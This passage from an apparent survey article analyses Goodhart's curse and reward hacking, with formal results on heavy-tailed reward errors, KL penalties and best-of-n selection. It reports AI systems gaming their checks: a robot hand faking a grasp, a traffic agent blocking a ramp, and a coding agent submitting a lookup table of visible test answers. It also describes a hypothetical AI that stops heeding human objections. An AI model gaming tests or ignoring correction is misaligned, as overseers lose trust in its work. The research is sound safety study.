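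The correction also works on Yudkowsky's ten actions. Their true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, which we can use as a rough normal prior. The weight on the estimate is then 0.98 for the good actions and 0.02 for the bad ones. To be picked, a bad action would now need an estimate of nearly 770, which practically never happens because it is almost eight standard deviations of the estimate's error above the true value.

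But this skepticism works only if the decision maker knows that the noise for the bad actions has a standard deviation of 100. If the decision maker believes it is 20, the bad actions' weight rises to 0.36 and a bad action wins about four times in five, which is hardly better than with no skepticism.

Ben-Haim asks where the prior and the error distribution are supposed to come from. Gelman recalls that he, Rogard and Lu used a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. However, the spread of the estimates mixes real differences with errors, and separating the two requires knowing how large the errors are. titotal points out that charity evaluators rarely learn the true effects, and that assuming independent errors leads to overcorrection if the errors are correlated. The formula also assumes normal distributions, and it fails for some heavy-tailed errors.

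Yudkowsky expects a wide search to find whatever flaws the prior and the estimated variances contain. The numbers above support this, since an option whose noise is underestimated keeps an advantage over options whose noise is estimated correctly. The AI researcher Abram Demski claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019).

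### Goodhart's curse

The quantities estimated so far (dollars, lives and barrels of oil) have been well defined. Yudkowsky's Goodhart's curse extends the optimizer's curse to errors in the definition of the goal. If people try to convey their values V to a powerful AI and it ends up maximizing U instead, it will tend to find places where U is higher than V. This happens even if the AI isn't hostile to V, because it searches for very high values of U, and places where U is too high are overrepresented among them.

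An obvious repair is to have the AI treat U as a provisional estimate and improve it as it learns. Yudkowsky agrees that designers should want this, but asks what exactly the AI would be estimating. Someone has to specify a formal target, T, in the hope that it means the same as V. The total error then has two parts:

$$U - V = (U - T) + (T - V)$$

For the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, V was whether the hand actually grasped it, T was the evaluators' judgment of the video, and U was the reward model's prediction of that judgment.

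Learning reduces $U - T$ but not $T - V$, because T determines what counts as evidence. An evaluator's verdict can correct a model's prediction of verdicts, but it can't show that the model should be predicting something else. Someone outside the learning process has to notice that and change T, as OpenAI did by adding white lines to the scene. As learning removes the errors in $U - T$, the overestimates left for an optimizer to find are those in $T - V$.

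### Does uncertainty about values protect?

Another proposal is to keep the AI unsure about what people want. The AI would hold a probability distribution over possible goals, avoid actions that might be terrible under some of them, and treat human objections as evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his group at Berkeley favor this kind of approach.

The protection depends on the AI being uncertain about T in the same places where U differs from V. Yudkowsky argues that a wide search would find the exceptions. In some, the AI would underestimate its own uncertainty, as the decision maker above did by assuming a standard deviation of 20 when it was actually 100. In others, the AI would be rightly confident about T, but T would not be what people want.

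Yudkowsky illustrates the latter with an AI whose designers have defined human values by reference to human brains. At first it knows little about brains, so it treats a shout of "stop" as information about its target. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that giving people heroin best satisfies the target as defined. From then on, shouting adds no information. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's ignorance had kept it from acting on the error.

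Designers could try to make the uncertainty permanent, but if no evidence can change the AI's beliefs about T, human objections can't either. Designers could instead make the AI so cautious that it never underestimates a danger. Yudkowsky expects that such an AI might never act, or that its programmers would switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe. In the second case, he expects the search to find flaws in their idea of "safe".

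Defenders of the proposal can answer that the heroin example assumes a bad prior. If V is among the goals the AI considers possible, and the AI correctly understands how people's behavior reflects their values, then enough evidence should lead it to V, and its loss of uncertainty would be harmless. This reply is sound, but it leaves open whether anyone can write such a prior. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It is uncertain and willing to learn, but none of the possibilities it considers is close to what people want.

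Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, is more hopeful. His *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* argues that maximizing expected value in the ordinary way can work as long as the designers include everything they know and everything they are unsure about. *AISC team report*, from an AI safety research program, accepts that an agent with ideal beliefs would do as well as its knowledge allows, but doubts that a real agent could have such beliefs. Priors are hard to specify, and they matter most for the best-looking actions, because those usually lie far from the cases for which the designers have data, where nobody can check the prior.

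Even an agent with well-calibrated uncertainty can put all its effort into a goal that is probably wrong. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes an agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is correct and works on those that are easy to raise. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to a demanding goal that gains 1 point per hour of work, and 10% to a crude one that gains 100. An hour on the demanding goal is worth 0.9 points in expectation and an hour on the crude one is worth 10, so the agent spends all its hours on the crude goal. With diminishing returns, it would switch once the crude goal became hard to improve further.

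An AI that knows where it is ignorant will still avoid some disasters, possibly most of them if its abilities are limited. But Yudkowsky's argument shows that the AI can lose this protection as it learns, unless its target was right to begin with. The argument doesn't establish how much harm would follow, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies.

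## When optimizing a flawed score helps, stalls or does harm

Several groups have since worked out such conditions for simple models. Most of them split the proxy reward into the true reward and an error:

$$U = V + X$$

The response with the highest U is worth less than its score on average, but it may still be much better than a random one. Whether it is depends on how common extreme errors are and whether bad responses have larger errors than good ones.

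### Normal errors

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true reward V and an error X, which are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The highest of 1,000 proxy scores then averages about 4.6. V and X contribute equally to that average, so the winner's true reward averages about 2.3. With a million draws, the winner's score averages about 6.9 and its true reward about 3.4. Selecting from more draws therefore increases the true reward, even though the gap between it and the proxy score also widens.

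Larger errors slow this progress but don't reverse it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the expected true reward is a tenth of the score, by the shrinkage formula from the previous section. The best of 1,000 then scores about 10.2 and has an expected true reward of about 1.0, still above the average of 0.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow normal errors to be correlated with the true reward. Let V have variance $a$, X variance $b$, and the two covariance $c$. Among responses that score above a high threshold $m$, the average true reward approaches

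$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

They assume that $a$ is larger than $b$, which keeps this fraction positive. If $c$ were below $-a$, the fraction would be negative, and stronger selection would lower V. But $a+c$ is also the covariance of U and V, so such a proxy would already be negatively correlated with the true reward among ordinary responses, and even a small test would show this.

### Heavy-tailed errors

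Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that extreme selection can also achieve nothing. Their theorem assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed: when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, V needs a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that for some $p > 1$

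$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{t^p\,\Pr(V>t)}{\Pr(X>t)} = 0$$

Under these conditions,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

so the responses with the most extreme scores are no better on average than responses picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because the result is only as bad as not optimizing at all. For a language model, that would mean alignment training had made it no better than the model it started from.

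When the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, a huge score probably comes from a huge error. Suppose the score is the sum of a true reward V, which is standard normal, and an error X. A score of 10 could come from V = 5 and X = 5, or from V = 0 and X = 10. A true reward of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than one of 0. If the error is also standard normal, an error of 10 is about $2\times10^{16}$ times rarer than one of 5, so the even split is much more likely. But if the density of the error falls as $1/x^4$, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than one of 5, and the combination of V = 0 and X = 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split.

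The table gives the average true reward at three proxy scores, with V standard normal throughout.

| Distribution of the error | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A score of 10 turns up about once in 900 draws with the t-distributed error, but only about once in a trillion with normal errors. Heavy-tailed errors therefore quickly produce high scores that reflect little true value.

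Laplace errors are the borderline case. Each additional point of error is rarer by the same factor, however large the error already is, so beyond a certain score any further increase comes entirely from error and the expected true reward levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate this plateau in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* for exponential errors and a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors average 0.2, the expected true reward levels off at 0.81. If they average 1, it levels off at 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random pick.

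Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, giving V twice the standard deviation of X in most runs. The true reward kept rising when the errors were normal. When they were lognormal or t-distributed, it peaked after roughly 100 to 1,000 draws in five of six settings, and after many more in the sixth. Selection never helped noticeably when the errors came from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite.

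Optimizing a proxy can fail even when it correlates highly with the true reward. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the correlation is 0.99999, but the errors follow a power law, and the true reward falls back to its average under strong enough selection. By their rule of thumb for such errors, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

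But the decline may come too late to matter. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-n with up to 512 draws and t-distributed errors. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, the true reward clearly declined in every setting. With 30 degrees of freedom, which makes extreme errors much rarer, the true reward was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

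### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

RLHF usually penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not help if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. In that case, for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the starting policy below $\varepsilon$.

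To construct one, pick a very high score $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses that score above it to $c/t$. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average proxy reward, at a KL cost of about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as $t$ rises. Suppose $\Pr(U>t) = t^{-3}$, and take $t$ = 1,000,000 and $c$ = 100. The policy draws one response in 10,000 from the extreme tail. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats. If the rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

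In the other 9,999 cases this policy behaves almost exactly as it did at the start, so it is hardly any better by the designers' standard. Kwa and colleagues show that if V is light-tailed, any gain in V disappears as the KL divergence approaches zero, whether or not V and X are independent. But they prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then V grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

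Training may not find such policies even if they exist. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which leaves room for V to improve. They worry more about training that caps the KL divergence or keeps adjusting the penalty to reach a target divergence. To show the failure can occur, they trained a small language model with such a target and added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The proxy reward passed a billion, and the responses filled up with "the".

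In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. This makes the tails heavier but preserves the ranking of responses. When they trained on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, true reward, as measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed.

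Best-of-n would pick the same responses before and after the transformation because it uses only their ranking. It also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was before selection, so the construction above doesn't work for moderate n. Accordingly, Zhang and colleagues find that best-of-n is less prone to this failure than training with a KL penalty.

### The tails of real reward models

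The present danger from this depends on how reward models' scores are distributed in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One, based on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the distribution of its scores looked approximately normal. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, also had an approximately normal distribution of scores on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. Its scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

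Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used a search algorithm to look for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only about 2.2 and was extremely unlikely under the Llama model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. Best-of-n gains far more reward at the same divergence.

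This is reasonably good evidence that heavy tails were not a problem for these two models. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, since the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A light tail in U suggests a light tail in X but doesn't prove it. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues described common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model, with a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail. Measurements taken before optimization may therefore miss a heavier tail that appears during it.

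Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward should never make it decline, yet in experiments with reward models it often rises and then falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the true reward.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

If a score's errors are independent of the true reward $V$, selecting high-scoring responses may not raise the average true reward, but it cannot lower it. A response passes a threshold $t$ if its error is at least $t - V$, so better responses need smaller errors and are at least as likely to pass.

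Even normally distributed errors can make optimization harmful if they vary more for bad responses. Gui and colleagues prove that under extreme selection, the chosen responses come from whichever level of true reward has the largest error variance, even if it is the lowest level. The log-probability of reaching a high score $s$ is roughly $-s^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. The advantage from a larger $\sigma$ therefore grows with $s^2$, while the advantage from a higher true reward $V$ grows only with $s$. Among Yudkowsky's ten actions, the bad ones likewise had much noisier estimates than the good ones.

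Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the case in which every answer is either correct or incorrect. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls toward zero. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at around

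$$n^\star = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. Raising the larger standard deviation to 1.5 lowers $n^\star$ to about 7. These estimates are rough and tend to be too low, but they show how sensitive the crossover is to the spread of the incorrect scores.

Picking the higher-scoring of two samples is more accurate than taking a single sample whenever a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. When the best of n samples is picked and n is large, accuracy depends on the tails of the score distributions. A reward model can therefore do well in pairwise tests but fail when n is large, or do poorly in pairwise tests but succeed when n is large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same four patterns as Yano and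 colleagues: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline.

Reducing the errors in a score can make the results of optimizing it worse. Kwa and colleagues start with a true reward V that follows a standard normal distribution and larger normal errors, under which V grows without limit as optimization increases. They then remove the error from every response whose V lies outside the range from −1 to 1. High scores then come almost entirely from responses inside that range, so V stops growing. They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because responses with V = 1 need the smallest error in that range to reach a given high score.

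El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the true reward V, but have heavier tails where V is lower. As selection becomes more extreme, the average V falls toward minus infinity. Checking the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

### Strong, weak and benign regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify the outcomes of optimizing a proxy by the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi redefine the terms by what happens to the true reward and add a benign regime.

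| Regime | True reward under extreme selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed V with independent, light-tailed errors |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, but the correlation among top scorers vanishes | V and X both normal, with V more variable |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed V with independent, heavy-tailed errors |
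| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest where V is low |

The change in definition affects how errors that follow a power law and are independent of the true reward are classified. Such errors can make the score and the true reward negatively correlated among top scorers, which counts as strong Goodhart under the 2024 definition. The 2025 definition classifies the same case as weak because the true reward only returns to its average.

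In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong regime, the true reward is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly when it is close to 0. If the smallest error is 1 and the density of the errors falls as $1/x^3$, responses scoring above 100 have an average true reward of about 1/10,000. If the density falls as $1/x^4$, the average is about 1/1,000,000. The lighter tail does more damage here because a large error requires an even smaller true reward. This reversal depends on how the example links the true reward to the error, so it isn't a general rule, but it shows that the tail of the errors alone doesn't determine the outcome.

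### Is independence plausible?

For reward models, independence is hard to defend. Padding can make an answer worse and also cause it to be overrated, and the robot hand earned approval for seeming to grasp an object when it was only hovering in front of it. The relationship between reward and quality can also change after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a reward predicts acceptable outputs in the training data, but optimizing it lowers the share of acceptable outputs in use.

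Gui and colleagues avoid assuming anything about errors. They rank responses by score and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward at position $u$, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

In best-of-n sampling, the expected true quality of the selected response can decline as n grows only if $Q$, the average true quality of responses with a given score, decreases somewhere as the score rises. At n = 64, about half the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, where errors hardly affect a reward model's average accuracy.

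They applied this test to reward models on sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all occurred in code generation. In a separate experiment, they hid the question from a reward model scoring 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at four answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. With the question visible, none of the reward models they tested showed a clear decline.

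These results are reassuring for best-of-n at modest values of n. They can't show what happens under stronger optimization, because a defect confined to the top thousandth of responses has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The formal results support the second claim better than the first, because they show that the strong regime is possible but not how often real errors have the required structure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed, flawed objective causes catastrophe, while random behavior is safe. Under those conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right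 amount produces valuable outcomes.

### What bounded rewards change

Strictly speaking, a language model's rewards are always bounded, because there are only finitely many responses of limited length. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. A low ceiling on the score of each response blocks their construction. If no response can score above 5, producing top-scoring responses once in 10,000 times adds almost nothing to the average. Limiting only the average doesn't block it, because a few enormous scores can still bring the average close to its limit while the policy otherwise stays the same.

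Ceilings can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward makes it ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. A ceiling also doesn't correct a wrong ranking. Best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the samples, so squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order has no effect on it.

Bounding rewards during training can help a lot. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model with PPO and had another language model compare its responses with those of the supervised model it started from. The model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length. When they instead subtracted the score of a reference response and passed the difference through a sigmoid, which flattens out at high scores,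 the model won 71%. But clipping scores to within one standard deviation of the mean also bounds them, and the model trained that way won none. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which doesn't use a value function. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that much of the benefit comes from more stable value estimates.

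## Why larger search spaces make the problem worse

An optimizer that compares more options reaches a higher proxy reward, because it can always keep the best option it already had. However, with more options, errors in the proxy are also more likely to determine which one it picks. The largest ordinary error grows slowly with the number of options, and this growth is often harmless. But a wider search is also more likely to reach rare outputs that the proxy badly overrates, and selecting one of these can cancel all the gains from optimization.

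### How the largest error grows

Suppose a reward model scores $n$ responses with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that an error exceeds $z$ is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$, so about $ne^{-z^2/2}$ of the responses have errors above $z$. The largest error lies near the point where this number falls to one:

$$n\,e^{-z^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = \sqrt{2\ln n}$$

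For $n$ = 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, the formula gives 2.1, 3.7 and 5.3. The exact averages are slightly lower, at 1.5, 3.2 and 4.9, because the formula is an approximation that overstates the tail.

Going from a thousand candidates to a million therefore adds only about 1.6 standard deviations. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. If their errors were independent, the largest would be around 47 standard deviations. Similar answers share much of their error, so the real figure is lower.

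An agent that makes many decisions can search a huge space of policies with little computation. Suppose it makes 100 decisions, each between two equally good options whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If it chooses at random, its total error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. If it always takes the higher-scoring option, it finds the highest-scoring of $2^{100}$ possible policies with only 100 comparisons, and it overestimates its total reward by 56 on average.

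### Rare exploits

Now suppose that one response in 10,000 exploits a bug in the reward model and scores higher than any ordinary response. Best-of-n picks an exploit whenever its sample contains one, which has a probability of

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

The table shows how this affects the true reward if ordinary responses have standard normal true rewards and errors, and an exploit has a true reward of −5.

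| n | Chance of picking an exploit | Average true reward if no exploits existed | Average true reward with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | −2.2 |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 3.0 | −5.0 |

The true reward peaks at about 1.8 near $n$ = 300. Testing the starting model would probably not reveal the danger. Someone who reads 1,000 of its responses has a 90% chance of seeing no exploit, and would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

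*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from a search over computer programs. Coding agents wrote 30 kinds of software from scratch, and a search procedure decided which versions to develop further. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the instructions also required.

When the task was to write a C compiler, an agent wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In the same run, it also ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it. Deliberate exploits like this were rare in the benchmark, but finding one is enough when the search keeps the highest-scoring version.

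### Gradient training as search

Reinforcement learning searches the possible responses by sampling them, without listing and comparing them all. A training run with 512 responses per batch samples 51,200 in 100 batches. If one response in 10,000 is an exploit, the run has a 99.4% chance of sampling at least one. The exploit scores far above what the value function predicted, so its advantage is large and PPO makes its tokens more likely. If each round multiplies the exploit's probability by 1.2, it grows from one response in 10,000 to half of all responses in about 47 rounds. The trained policy retains the exploits it has found, whereas best-of-n has to find one again for every prompt.

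Training can also reach outputs that the starting model would almost never produce, because at each step the policy only needs to sample something slightly more overrated than before. If the reward model scores slightly padded answers slightly too high, the policy learns to pad more, and the next batch contains answers with even more padding, which the reward model also overrates.

A policy's KL divergence from its starting model limits how far it can concentrate on rare exploits. A policy that produces only exploits that the starting model gives once in 10,000 responses has a divergence of 9.2 nats. At 19.0 nats, which one of Stiennon and colleagues' policies reached, a policy could in principle produce only outputs that the starting model gives once in 180 million responses. Some of a real policy's divergence comes from changes that don't affect the score, so real policies are less selective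 than this.

Gradient training follows paths along which the score keeps rising, so it can miss an isolated exploit. It can miss a good solution for the same reason, which may be why the robot arm learned to flip the brick.

### Experiments with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They define an agent's optimization power as the effective size of the space of policies it can search. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID outbreak response, the Atari game Riverraid and blood sugar control for a patient. For each, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, for a total of nine proxies. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others replaced the goal with something similar, and one monitored only part of the road.

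"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) varied agents' capability in four ways: the size of the network, the length of training, the resolution of the agent's actions and the accuracy of its observations. With five of the nine proxy rewards tested, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. With four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold.

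In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true reward favored short commutes, while the proxy favored a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge into the traffic. Larger ones learned to stop a car on the ramp, which blocked everyone behind it and let the highway traffic flow freely. This can raise the average speed even though the blocked drivers never arrive. Suppose twelve cars would average 20 meters per second if they all merged. If two wait on the ramp and the other ten drive at 30, the average rises to 25.

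Pan and colleagues varied action resolution by rounding the agent's accelerations to multiples of a fixed step. Making the step smaller left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Finer control gave the agent more policies to choose from, and some of the additional ones were better at earning proxy reward than at serving the drivers.

The sudden drops are the most worrying result, because a developer who tested only weaker agents would have seen no sign of them. But Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to study failure, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often flawed rewards cause harm. Neither Riverraid proxy caused a decline.

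A larger search space also contains better options, and several experiments on language models found that stronger models did no worse. In OpenAI's experiments, larger policies did not overoptimize more than smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues found that all models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked their rewards less. The lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data.

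These results are compatible with the traffic experiment because the two differ in which behavior earns the highest proxy reward. For every program in SpecBench, a correct implementation passes all the visible tests, so a model that can write one doesn't need a shortcut. In the traffic task, blocking the ramp earned more proxy reward than merging well, and greater skill brought the agent closer to blocking it. More capability should help when good behavior earns the highest proxy reward and hurt when some other behavior does, but developers often don't know which case they are in.

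A stronger model and a longer search can also have opposite effects. In SpecBench, a longer search didn't reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden results, and often enlarged it in the worst runs. The gap also grew with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. This trend is noisy, and part of it probably reflects difficulty, since getting many features to work together is harder in a large program even for an agent that isn't exploiting anything.

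### How accurate a proxy must be

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, calculate how many errors a proxy can contain before the worst outcome becomes possible. In their simplest model the world has $N$ states, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and U differs from V in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If people consider no state perfect, meaning worth exactly 1, then a proxy that leads a strong optimizer to the worst state exists whenever

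$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{N}$$

It only has to give the worst state a score of 1 and be right about all the others.

Their example is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four states. People value three of the states at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about a quarter of the states and scores the crash highest. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, and a proxy can be wrong about fewer than one in a million of them and still score a crash highest.

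The result is less bleak if people consider some states perfect. With $m$ such states, and at least three levels of true reward, the threshold rises to $(m+1)/N$, because the proxy must also underrate every perfect state. If 5% of states are perfect however large the world is, a proxy can be wrong about 5% of states without leading to the worst state, though it could still lead to a fairly bad one. Cross and colleagues also stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. Their model does not address how often training would produce one.

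### How many bits a safe reward needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent about V to make the agent safe. In their model, an outcome is everything the agent goes on to observe, which for a coding agent would include all future prompts, data and test results. The reward depends only on the outcome. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about. Attainability depends on the environment, which the agent knows when it acts but the designer doesn't know when writing U.

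Their main theorem gives a lower bound on $I(V;U)$, the number of bits of information that U contains about V:

$$I(V;U) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[s\log_2\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments that might be the real one. The safety threshold $s$ is the lowest average true reward that isn't catastrophic. The quantity $q$ is the average true reward from optimizing a goal unrelated to what people want, plus half its standard deviation. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and that V has no bearing on what is attainable.

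A toy case shows where the factor $1/p$ comes from. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. Every policy leads to one attainable outcome, and 90% of policies lead to safe ones because most do nothing of consequence. An agent that picks a policy at random is then safe 90% of the time. An agent that skillfully pursues an unrelated goal in effect picks a random attainable outcome, so it is safe only 1% of the time.

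To estimate how much information U would need for the skilled agent to match the random one, suppose that every outcome carries a label from 1 to 1,000 and that only the outcomes with one particular label will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which label, so U has to rank a safe outcome first within every label. For a single label, being right 90% of the time takes at least 5.5 bits. Knowing which outcomes are safe under one label gives no information about the others, so U needs at least 5,500 bits in total. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, it needs at least 5.5 million.

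Even with an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is about 690 megabytes, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitive, because specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the designer would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The bound reaches a terabyte per outcome, however, only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Each halving of $q$ adds less than one bit, so $q$ would have to be halved trillions of times.

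The human comparisons used in current methods supply little information on their own. Each of the 64,832 choices that Stiennon and colleagues collected can convey at most one bit. But their reward model started from a language model trained on human writing, which contains a great deal of information about what people want.

### Independent rewards and fixed objectives

The assumption that true rewards are independent across outcomes is hard to accept. Under it, an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about another that differs only in the wording of a log file. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version of their result, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and $p$ becomes the attainability of a whole group.

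Treating equally good outcomes as a group can greatly reduce the factor $1/p$. Suppose a group contains 1,000 such outcomes, each independently attainable with probability 1 in 1,000. The probability that at least one is attainable is 63%, so the factor falls from 1,000 to 1.6. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If either all 1,000 are attainable or none are, the factor stays at 1,000.

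Their reply is convincing for small groups of near-identical outcomes but less so for the broad categories people care about. "The power grid keeps working" covers an enormous variety of outcomes, and some of them are almost always attainable. The theorem gives good reason to think a designer can't list safe outcomes one by one, but we can conclude much less from it about a reward that captures general features of what people want.

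The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes U before the agent learns about its environment. In the toy case, a designer who could find out which label was attainable would need only 5.5 bits instead of 5,500. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep learning about human preferences as they work, by receiving feedback and asking about outcomes they are unsure of. The Atari experiments support this to some extent, since persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen reward models. But the designer must give the feedback before the damage is done and recognize a bad outcome when the agent proposes it.

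### Goldilocks' Law

Even a proxy with very little information about V can be useful if the agent doesn't push it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start from $P_0$, which spreads probability evenly over the policies that look best to someone who knows neither V nor the environment. The agent then chooses a distribution $P$ over policies to maximize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[U] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

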